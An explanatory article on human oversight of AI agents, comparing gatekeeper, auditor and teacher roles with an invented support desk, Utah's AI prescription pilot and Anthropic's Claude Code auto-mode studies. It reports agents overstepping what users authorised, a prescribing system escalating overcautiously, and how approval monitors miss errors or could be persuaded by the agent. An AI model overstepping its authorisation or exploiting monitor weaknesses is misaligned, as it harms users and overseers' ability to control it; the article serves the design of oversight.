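# Gatekeeper, auditor and teacher: three roles for people overseeing AI systems, and why organisations often use only the first

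## Three jobs for people who work alongside an AI system

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to monitor a system, check what it produces, and override or correct it. It matters most for AI agents, which produce text but also use tools to take actions, such as issuing a refund or running a command. A customer misinformed by a chatbot may notice and ask again, but an agent may have paid a mistaken refund before anyone notices. Testing before release cannot rule out such mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build agents to work across many situations without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take.

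People can step in at three points. A gatekeeper reviews a single proposed action and approves or rejects it before the agent carries it out. An auditor reviews a sample of completed actions and estimates how often the agent goes wrong and in what ways. A teacher works between one version of the system and the next, looking for patterns in the failures people have found. The teacher then changes the system and stores tests that show whether the change worked.

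### What there is to oversee

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, represent an agent system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that controls what text reaches it, which tools it can use and when it must stop. E is the environment, where actions have their effects, and U is the person or institution that delegates the task. On a customer-support desk, the environment includes the order records and the payment system, and the delegator is the company. The model selects a step, the harness carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to select the next step.

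Two parts of the harness matter for oversight. The prompt is the standing written instructions that steer a deployed model ("refund only the items the customer reports as damaged"). The approval gate is where the harness holds an action until a person responds. A company can rewrite its prompt or move its gates without retraining the model. Zhu and Cai cite research on coding agents in which a redesigned interface changed performance while the model stayed the same. A teacher can therefore do useful work even at a company that rents its model.

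Zhu and Cai also rank the levels of authority a delegator can give an agent, from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to making changes directly. A company can give the same agent different levels of authority for different tasks. For example, it can let the agent answer questions about delivery dates unsupervised but require a person to approve every account closure.

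### An invented support desk

A single invented example, set in customer support, makes the roles easier to compare. The setting is realistic because customer support was the most common customer-facing use of AI in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, with 74% of surveyed financial firms at the pilot stage or beyond.

In the invented example, a support agent handles 10,000 cases a week. Most are routine, but 400 involve a high-risk action, meaning one whose harm would be large and hard to undo. The high-risk actions here are large refunds and account closures.

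| Invented weekly figures | Cases | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Routine | 9,600 | 192 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 212 | 2.1% |

A reviewer costs $40 an hour. An approval takes three minutes, so it costs $2. An audit takes five minutes, because the auditor has to reconstruct what happened, and costs about $3.33. Approving all 400 high-risk actions each week takes 20 hours and costs $800. Approving every action would take 500 hours a week, the full-time work of about a dozen people, and cost $20,000.

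A real company would know that it had 10,000 cases and some complaints, but it would not know the figures in the "wrong" column, and that is much of the reason oversight is difficult.

### One wrong refund

In the same invented example, a customer buys two lamps for $600 and writes that one arrived cracked. Company policy is to refund the damaged item. The agent proposes to refund the whole order, and a refund that large counts as high-risk.

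The proposal stops at the approval gate, where the gatekeeper opens the order, sees that it was for two lamps and that the customer complained about only one, and refuses. This saves the company $300. Gatekeepers miss some wrong proposals, but they prevent the harm from those they catch, which neither of the other roles can do. However, the refusal settles only this refund. If nobody does anything further with it, the agent will make the same kind of proposal the next time a customer reports one cracked lamp out of two.

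Now suppose the gatekeeper is in a hurry and approves the refund. Some days later, an auditor draws a sample of completed cases that includes this one, compares the refund with the order and the policy, and marks it wrong. The company may be able to recover the $300, but the mark is mainly useful as part of a count. An auditor who examines 200 routine cases, picked at random, will find four wrong ones on average, and can infer that roughly 2% of routine cases go wrong. A gatekeeper's refusals can't support that inference, because the gatekeeper never sees routine cases. The same mistake on an order of two $10 mugs, for example, would go out unchecked. Of the 212 wrong cases in the invented week, 192, or about nine in ten, are routine cases that the gatekeeper never saw.

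The teacher starts from what the others have found: refusals, cases that auditors have marked wrong, and escalations. An escalation is a case that the agent or the customer hands to a person because the agent cannot or should not settle it, such as a complaint that mentions a lawyer. The person who receives it has to work out what to do, whereas a gatekeeper only has to approve or refuse a proposal.

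Reading through these cases, the teacher notices that several involve an order of many items with one of them damaged. The teacher then does three things:

- writes a test case from the lamp order, made up of the customer's message, the order record and the correct outcome, a refund of $300;
- adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to match the refund to the items reported as damaged;
- runs the new version against the full test set, the company's store of cases with known good outcomes.

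The full run checks for regressions, which are cases the system handled correctly before a change and gets wrong after it. With the new line in its prompt, the agent might start refunding one lamp when the customer wrote that the whole box was crushed.

None of this recovers the $300, but it changes how many such refunds the agent issues in later weeks, whatever the amount and whether or not they pass through a gate. In the invented example, a change that removed one in ten of the wrong routine cases would prevent about 19 a week, while a gatekeeper who never made a mistake would stop 20. The comparison favours the teacher by counting all errors equally, although a wrong account closure does more harm than a wrong $10 refund. It also assumes the change works, which a company has to check each time.

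### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Companies and regulators usually describe oversight in different terms. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as a person who takes part in a particular decision that an algorithm also helps to make. They report that, in common usage, a human on the loop oversees the decision process, while a human off the loop neither takes part nor oversees. Their own definition of "in the loop" includes many people whom others would describe as "on the loop", and it does not require the person to be good at the job.

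They also call their definition misleading, because it directs attention to one decision and away from everyone else who shapes the system, including the people who evaluate its decisions afterwards. They use an elevator as an example. If the loop consists of moving the car between floors, no human has been in it since elevator operators disappeared, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in it. A support desk has the same ambiguity, and a loop drawn around a single refund includes the gatekeeper but leaves out the auditor and the teacher.

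A second difficulty is that people use the one phrase for several arrangements. Prove AI's *Four arrangements, one name*, a blog post from a software vendor, takes a bank's queue of money-laundering alerts and finds four set-ups that firms sell as "human in the loop":

- an analyst approves every item before it closes;
- an analyst sees only the exceptions above some threshold;
- a quality team samples finished items;
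- someone signs off a whole batch at the end of the period.

The post has no survey data on how common each of the four set-ups is, but they are easy to tell apart. According to the post, the Cambridge survey uses "in the loop" only for AI that needs a person's approval, and "on the loop" for AI that acts by itself while a person can intervene. Only the first set-up counts as "in the loop".

Prove AI proposes that firms report a coverage ratio, the share of items that a person reviewed. The invented support desk, with only a gatekeeper, has a ratio of 400 out of 10,000, or 0.04. The ratio is useful and firms could start reporting it right away, but it is less decisive than the post suggests. A company that abolished its approval gate and audited 400 cases a week would also score 0.04, without blocking any of the AI's actions. Firms should therefore report whether the person reviewed the items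 before or after the AI acted.

Even with that note, a reader could not tell whether the system improves. A gatekeeper who refuses the same whole-order refund every Monday for a year is still in the loop. A supervisor who watches a live dashboard and repeatedly stops the agent is still on the loop, even if no correction ever reaches the prompt. *The agentic enterprise*, a guide by the consultancy Board of Innovation, has a good question about whether the checkpoint is teaching the agent or only slowing it down.

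Mitchell and colleagues trace today's phrase "human in the loop" to separate traditions. In aviation, the person was there to prevent harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise an attack. In machine learning, the person's interactions with a system could serve as data for training it. So the phrase may well imply teaching to a machine-learning researcher, while in a bank's description of its controls it generally implies approval.

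### Where the three names fit

"Gatekeeper", "auditor" and "teacher" are descriptive labels that no standard defines, and other writers divide the roles differently. The closest parallel comes from Scott Brinker, who writes the marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec. He places people in the loop, on it, at its edge, before it and after it. His person "after the loop" both audits outcomes and improves the agent, which combines the auditor and teacher roles. They are separate here because a company can run audits for years and file the results without changing anything.

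| Role | Prove AI's arrangement | Position in chiefmartec |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Approval before action | In the loop |
| Auditor | Spot-check sampling, or sign-off on a finished batch | After the loop |
| Teacher | None | After the loop, and before it when writing instructions |
| Person who takes escalations | Exceptions only | At the edge |

A person who watches an agent live and can halt it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three roles. Bannerman's framework for practitioners, *Beyond 'human in the loop'*, treats this real-time monitoring as separate from approval workflows and the review of samples. Leaving it out matters little for a support desk, where a refund takes seconds and a watcher would rarely be quick enough to interrupt one. It would matter more for an agent that works on one task for hours.

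The meanings of these role names also vary. Digital Compliance Academy's *Human in the loop* uses "auditor" for the person who fact-checks each piece of AI-written text, whereas the auditor on the support desk reads a sample of finished cases. When comparing two organisations' oversight, it helps to ask when the person checks the work, how many cases they check, and what happens next.

One person can hold several roles, and in a small company one person probably will. In the invented example, a single full-time reviewer could approve all 400 high-risk actions in 20 hours and audit 240 completed cases in another 20. That would fill a 40-hour week, cost $1,600 and leave no time to write a test or change a prompt. The reviewer would also sometimes audit their own approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not gain from having its output approved,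 and a reviewer auditing their own decisions has a similar reason to be lenient.

Work done in one role can also help with another, with little extra effort. Open Practice Library's *Human in the loop* advises teams to write down reviewers' past judgements and treat them as precedent. A gatekeeper who types "only one lamp was damaged" when refusing the refund has already done part of the teacher's work. Approvals need more care. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a company treats every approval as proof that the agent was right, a tired reviewer's quick approvals become part of the signal that shapes the next version. The lamp refund wrongly approved on a busy afternoon would enter the test set as an example of good service.

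## Deciding which actions need approval before they run

A support agent can take many kinds of action, and a gatekeeper has time to check only a few of them. The company therefore has to decide in advance which actions wait for a person. One workable procedure is to list everything the agent can do, rate each action for the harm it could cause, and give it one of four treatments:

- forbid it, so that the harness refuses the action whoever asks for it;
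- hold it for human approval;
- send it to an automatic check, which is a fixed rule or a second AI model that allows or blocks the action;
- run it and log it, so that an auditor can find it later.

### Listing and rating the actions

The list starts from the tools in the harness, but one tool can cover very different actions. "Issue a refund" covers both a $10 mug and a $600 order, so the company should list refunds by size. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that operate a screen. A click is high-risk if it confirms a deletion. A typed command often leaves a clearer record than a click, but it can affect more files and systems at once. The company should therefore rate each action by what it does.

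The company then rates each action on its reversibility, the size of the harm, the number of people affected and the chance that the agent gets it wrong. Reversibility means whether the company could still undo the action by the time somebody noticed a mistake. A company may be able to cancel a refund within minutes but fail to get the money back a week later, when an auditor reads the case. A new system has no record of errors, so the company has to guess the chance of a mistake. It is safer to guess high and hold the action for approval until auditors have an estimate.

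The invented support desk might sort its actions like this:

| Action (invented) | Can the company undo it? | Harm if wrong | People affected | Chance of error | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | Very small | One | Low | Run and log |
| Quote a delivery date | Yes, with a correction | Small | One | Low | Run and log |
| Small refund | Partly | Small | One | Low | Automatic check |
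| Large refund | Partly | Large | One | Moderate | Human approval |
| Close an account | With difficulty | Large | One | Moderate | Human approval |
| Email every customer | No | Small for each | Thousands | Unknown | Forbid |
| Raise its own refund limit | Only for later refunds | Large | Many | Unknown | Forbid |

The automatic check on small refunds could be a line of code that compares the refund with the price of the damaged items, provided the agent has to record which items the customer reported. It would stop the agent from refunding a whole order of two mugs when only one had broken. The company loses nothing by forbidding the last two actions, because a support agent needs neither.

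Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on agent risks that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, describe similar tiers in commercial products. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires live supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person either confirm a proposal or take it over and change the details. Editing would also be useful at the support desk, where a gatekeeper could change the $600 lamp refund to $300 and send it without making the customer wait for a second proposal.

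Rating whole classes of action misses some risky cases. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, has four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversibility, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user has set. A company can rate stakes and reversibility in advance, but unusual behaviour and a user's own limits can be seen only in individual cases. In the invented example, a $20 refund would normally go out after the automatic check, but the harness should hold it if it is the customer's ninth refund that week.

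Sometimes the company can make an action safe enough to run without approval. Bengio and colleagues describe several proposals for undoing what an agent has done, including Google Cloud's idea of grouping the agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. The invented company could keep closed accounts recoverable for 30 days. Most wrong closures would then cause some inconvenience and require an apology, so closures might no longer need a gatekeeper.

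The harness has to enforce whatever treatment an action gets. A line in the prompt telling the agent to ask before closing an account works only if the agent follows it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing the permitted actions and approval points into a specification that separate software enforces, so the limits hold even when the agent ignores its instructions.

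### Why the agent's own confidence is a poor guide

Which actions need approval depends on how much harm an error would do, as well as how likely an error is. An agent's stated confidence, such as "95% sure", is at best an estimate of the likelihood, so it isn't enough to send a person only the cases the agent doubts. An agent that is 95% sure about closing an account still needs more checking than one that is 80% sure about a delivery date.

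The agent may also be confident and wrong. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives examples from its incident log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In one, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and it searched for jobs with similar names and tried to delete the closest match, which could have belonged to somebody else. An agent making this kind of mistake has no obvious reason to report doubt. The same is true of the invented lamp refund, where the order was real and the customer had reported damage.

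Anthropic also found that a second model was worse at spotting cases where the agent had overstepped when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. The engineers now withhold both from the second model, partly so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

A medical pilot in Utah has produced figures on how well an AI system judges when it needs help. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, and in the pilot's first phase a physician reviews every decision. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system proposed a renewal in 72% of cases over five months and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, before deciding on the rest. They judged 31% of the escalations overcautious.

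Those percentages imply that physicians wanted a closer look at about 26 of every 100 requests. The system had escalated about 19 of those and proposed renewals for the other six or seven. Fixed triggers cause some escalations, so an escalation is not quite the same as stated confidence. Still, a clinic that relied on the system to flag hard cases would have missed about a quarter of them and sent physicians eight or nine cases that did not need a closer look.

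It is still useful for an agent to report its uncertainty, and Bengio and colleagues include agents that do so among the tools for oversight. A sensible policy is to allow extra reviews when an agent is unsure, but never to skip a required review because it is confident.

### When approval pays for itself

The ratings will leave some borderline cases, and a simple calculation helps with those. Approval is worth its cost when

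p × c × L > r + d

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, and c is the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the gatekeeper stops. L is the loss from a wrong action that nobody can undo, r is the cost of the reviewer's time, and d is the cost of the delay. Each approval prevents an average loss of p × c × L. The company pays r + d on every action, including the many that were fine.

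Suppose that each wrong high-risk action at the hypothetical support desk costs $400 on average, and that delay raises the cost of each approval from $2 to $3.

| Invented class of action | p | c | L | Loss prevented per approval | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, good gatekeeper | 5% | 60% | $400 | $12.00 | $3 |
| High-risk, poor gatekeeper | 5% | 13.6% | $400 | $2.72 | $3 |
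| Routine, perfect gatekeeper | 2% | 100% | $15 | $0.30 | $3 |

A gatekeeper with a 60% catch rate stops 12 of the week's 20 wrong high-risk actions. This saves $4,800, and the approvals cost $1,200. At a catch rate of 13.6%, which is low but realistic, the approvals cost about $112 a week more than they save. The break-even rate is 15%, so the company cannot tell whether the gate saves money without measuring the gatekeeper's catch rate.

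Requiring approval for all routine cases would cost more than it saves, because even a perfect gatekeeper would prevent only 30 cents of loss per case. It might still be worthwhile for some of them. Suppose that 10% of refunds of $50 to $100 on orders with several items are mistakes, and each mistake loses $60. A gatekeeper who catches 60% of them would prevent an average of $3.60 of loss per approval, slightly more than the approval costs. The company would only discover such a group by auditing its routine cases.

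Gatekeepers also refuse some correct actions. If the hypothetical gatekeeper refuses 5% of correct proposals, and each of these refusals costs $20 because the customer has to write in again, that adds about $0.95 to the cost of every approval. The break-even catch rate rises from 15% to about 20%.

The loss figure should include harm to customers, who may bear most of it when a company closes the wrong account. A company that counts only its own losses will hold too few actions for approval. Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If an action has a one in 100,000 chance of losing $400,000, approval at a 60% catch rate prevents an average loss of only $2.40, so under the formula the action would run without approval. But a small company might not survive a $400,000 loss, and would do better to forbid the action or find a way to make it reversible.

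The catch rate may also fall as the queue grows, so requiring approval for one more class of action could make every other approval less useful.

### Using an automatic check instead of a person

A company can also give the gatekeeper's job to software. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative that sorts actions into three tiers:

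- tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check, as do specific actions that the user has chosen to allow;
- edits to files inside the user's project also run without a check, because the project's version history lets the user review them afterwards;
- everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a second AI model that allows or blocks it.

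Users often grant broad permissions for convenience, such as letting the agent run any command. Anthropic switches off the broadest permissions in the new mode because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the check.

The second model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it checks the action again, reasoning step by step, and may allow it. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

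| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. With only 52 cases, a measured rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only cases that an employee refused or somebody later flagged, so it leaves out overstepping that nobody noticed. A support desk couldn't assume that either rate would be the same for refunds as for software work.

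In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the model's instructions, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

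When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and brings in a person. A wrongful block therefore usually leads to only one retry, which is much less disruptive than a wrongful refusal at a support desk, where the customer has to write in again.

Anthropic presents the design as a clear improvement for users who would otherwise switch off approvals. It calls the change "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and warns against using the design in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

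A company can also put an automatic check in front of a gatekeeper. Suppose a check at the invented support desk stopped 10 of the 20 wrong high-risk proposals and none of the right ones. The gatekeeper would then see 390 proposals, of which 10, or 2.6%, were wrong. At a 60% catch rate, each approval would prevent about $6.15 of loss, still more than the $3 it costs. But the gatekeeper would cost $195 per error stopped, up from $100, so a better automatic check weakens the case for keeping the gate.

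### Approving a plan or approving each step

When a task takes several steps, a gatekeeper can approve the whole plan or each step. Suppose a customer of the invented company has opened two accounts by accident. The agent plans to copy the order history across, move $80 of store credit, refund a duplicate subscription and close the old account. Four approvals at $3 each would cost $12, and the customer would wait four times. The whole plan would take longer to read than a single step, but approving it once might cost $5. The gatekeeper would also see how the steps fit together. Someone who saw only the request to close the account might not notice that it still held the credit.

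An agent's plan is only a prediction of what it will do. Chen and colleagues point out that software can change between when an agent checks something and when it acts. The agent might find an unpaid order on the old account and improvise. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for deciding on permission each time the agent calls a tool, rather than granting broad trust at the start. They draw on complete mediation, an established security principle under which a system checks every attempt to use a resource as it happens. At that point the system can check the exact account and amount, which may not be known when the agent writes its plan.

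However, a person doesn't have to do all of those checks. They can approve the plan, and the harness can then compare each step with it. Steps that match go ahead, while any step that uses a different account, involves a larger amount or isn't in the plan goes back to the gatekeeper. The harness should require approval again just before running a step as hard to undo as closing an account.

Plan review only works if the plan names the accounts and the amounts. "Sort out the duplicate account" is as easy to misread as "clean up" was in Anthropic's example. Bengio and colleagues treat plan review as one of several tools a company can combine, depending on how long the task is and what is at stake.

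### Moving an action from approval to sampling

An action that needs approval today may not need it in six months if the company has improved the agent. Bengio and colleagues call this graduated autonomy, in which developers relax approval requirements as the agent builds a record of reliability. An auditor then checks a sample of these actions instead of someone approving each one beforehand.

The company should set the criteria for moving actions from approval to sampling before it starts collecting the record. Otherwise a manager with a long queue is likely to decide that whatever record exists is good enough. The approval rule supplies one criterion, because approval costs more than it saves when p falls below (r + d) ÷ (c × L). In the invented example, with a 60% catch rate, that is $3 ÷ $240, or 1.25%. The company could commit to moving large refunds to sampling once an audit, with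 a sample big enough to rule out luck, shows that fewer than 1.25% are wrong.

The company has to measure the error rate with an audit, because the gatekeeper's refusals can be misleading. If 5% of the 400 weekly proposals are wrong and the gatekeeper catches 13.6% of those, the gatekeeper will correctly refuse about three proposals a week, or 0.7% of the total. A company that used refusals as its measure of errors would conclude that the agent had comfortably passed the 1.25% test, and would remove the gate because the gatekeeper had missed most of the errors. A gate that weak is hardly worth having, but the company should respond by improving the checking, and it has no grounds for calling the agent reliable.

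The company also needs rules for going back to approval. Reasonable triggers are:

- a change to the model, the prompt or the agent's tools;
- an audit that finds an error rate above a limit fixed in advance, or a single very serious error;
- a change in the cases themselves, such as a new returns policy.

A change to the system is a reason to require approval again, because the track record comes from the old version and the new version may have regressions. This period of approval can be short. After a prompt change, for example, the invented company might run its test set and then hold the next 200 large refunds for approval.

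The company should need less evidence to restore approval than it needed to relax it. If it restores approval unnecessarily, it wastes $3 per action for a few weeks. If it keeps sampling while 5% of high-risk actions are wrong, it fails to prevent $12 of loss per high-risk action, assuming a good gatekeeper.

Companies have few rules for deciding which actions need approval. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that governance lags behind how companies grant and adjust autonomy. They also cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often. Many users may therefore be relaxing approval without set criteria.

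### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with Doctronic, launched in January 2026, is an unusually well-documented example of a plan to relax approval requirements over time. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules so that an AI system could renew prescriptions, at first with a physician's approval and later without it. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also describes pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, so the state must supervise a growing number of these arrangements.

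The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". They begin with a sorting of actions. The system may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only for the 192 drugs on an approved list. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and it must escalate cases that fall outside clinical guidelines. Renewals then move through three phases:

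| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase two is a useful intermediate step that the support desk could copy. Patients no longer wait for a physician, but physicians still review every case, so the state gets a full count of the errors they find before it switches to reviewing only a sample.

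Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication before the system renewed that class by itself. The signed agreement instead counts the first 250 patients across all the drugs together, which is a much weaker test for the less common drugs. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the list's category for preventing blood clots. If patients' requests were spread evenly over the list, phase one would include six or seven patients for all five drugs combined. The system could pass with almost no record on drugs where a missed interaction can cause serious bleeding.

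The criteria for moving between phases are also loose. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins. The agreement lists what the company will measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but its schedule of phases has no pass mark, so it doesn't establish whether 91% agreement is a success or a failure.

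The schedule also does not require a return to physician approval after a bad result or a software update, even though Doctronic plans regular updates. The state can modify or cancel the pilot at any time, but it would have to decide case by case to restore physician approval. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, worries that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

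The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. Officials declined, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer in April 2026, but it will no longer apply once phase two begins.

The American College of Physicians argues that agreement between the system and its reviewers does not by itself show that the system is safe to use without prior review. A physician who approves too readily will also produce a high agreement rate. Treating the gatekeeper's refusals as an error rate has the same problem. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has started an independent review.

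Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects more broadly that such designs make human review intermittent when it should be continuous. This objection would rule out all sampling, however low the error rate. It is stronger against a plan without pass marks than against sampling itself.

The state has moved slowly so far. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had heard of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The pilot was still in phase one when the state published the five-month results in May, so it had not yet moved from approval to later review.

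## What an approver needs, and how many errors approval catches

An approval gate prevents harm only when the gatekeeper notices that a proposed action is wrong. The 13.6% catch rate used above for a poor gatekeeper is a real measurement from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compares human approval with the automatic check that can now replace it in the company's coding agent.

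### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

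| | Dangerous commands stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Automatic check | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

With this many testers, the 95% interval for the human catch rate is about 12% to 16%, so chance cannot explain the result.

The automatic check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the check allowed. Those figures imply that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. A company using both would need a person to catch the 116 commands that the check missed, but the testers caught only about 5% of them.

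The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This decline fits what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them. However, Anthropic does not give the number of testers in each group, and testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

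The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in a post announcing that the automatic check would become the default. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The experiment also gives no rate of wrongful refusals for either side, even though a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the earlier tests the check raised few false alarms but missed 17% of real overstepping, so it may catch fewer than 89% of less obvious dangers.

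A support desk's gatekeeper might do better than the testers, because checking refunds would be the gatekeeper's main task, whereas the prompts interrupted the coding the testers had been hired to do. But a $600 refund that should have been $300 is probably harder to spot than a command chosen to be clearly dangerous, so the gatekeeper might also do worse. The 13.6% figure is therefore a sign of how badly approval can work, and a company would need to measure its own gatekeepers to know how many errors they catch.

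### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. It suspects that many users approve by reflex, although it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

The same people are evidently willing to reject plans. Plans arrive less often than permission prompts, and they describe something the user cares about. But a user may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39% doesn't show that people catch more errors in plans. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. A developer who assumes this may argue about the plan and then approve the steps with little checking.

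Anthropic's third comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

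This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose which mode to work in, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. A model graded the sessions and may have made mistakes. A bigger problem is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions with the automatic check and only 381 with manual approval. The shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though both modes had caused the same amount of harm. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity, but that does not remove any of these problems.

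### Why people miss the errors

Psychologists have studied similar failures for decades. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking it oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition that covers both omission errors, when people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, when they follow a wrong suggestion. In the lamp example, a gatekeeper who approves a refund for the whole order because the agent proposed it has made a commission error.

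*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment that measured both. Participants wrote prescriptions with or without software that warns of prescribing errors. Correct advice from the software reduced errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a warning it should have given, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without the software. A company that puts an automatic check in front of its gatekeeper should expect some of the same effect, because the gatekeeper may assume that any proposal that passed the check is fine.

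Rarity is another cause of missed errors. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study summarised in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The rarity of each kind of target matters too. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At the invented support desk, 5%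 of high-risk proposals are wrong, but a request to close the wrong customer's account might come up only once in several thousand.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that people mainly become more reluctant to report a target, while their ability to tell targets from everything else changes little. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses come from habit, because people press the key too soon after answering "nothing there" many times. The explanations suggest different remedies. Breaks should help with drifting attention, and giving the gatekeeper a few seconds to take back an approval should help with hasty clicks.

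Reading a refund request differs from searching an image, so the effect may not be the same size. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. A gatekeeper seldom finds out that quickly. But if reviewers at a support desk also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, approval will become less useful as the agent improves. Suppose the share of high-risk proposals that are wrong fell from 5% to 1%, and the catch rate fell from 60% to 40% because errors had become rarer. The gatekeeper would then stop fewer than two errors a week instead of 12, for the same 20 hours of work.

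The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before AI agents. She wrote about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where designers automated what they could and left people to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. She cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making the operator write down the readings did not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean.

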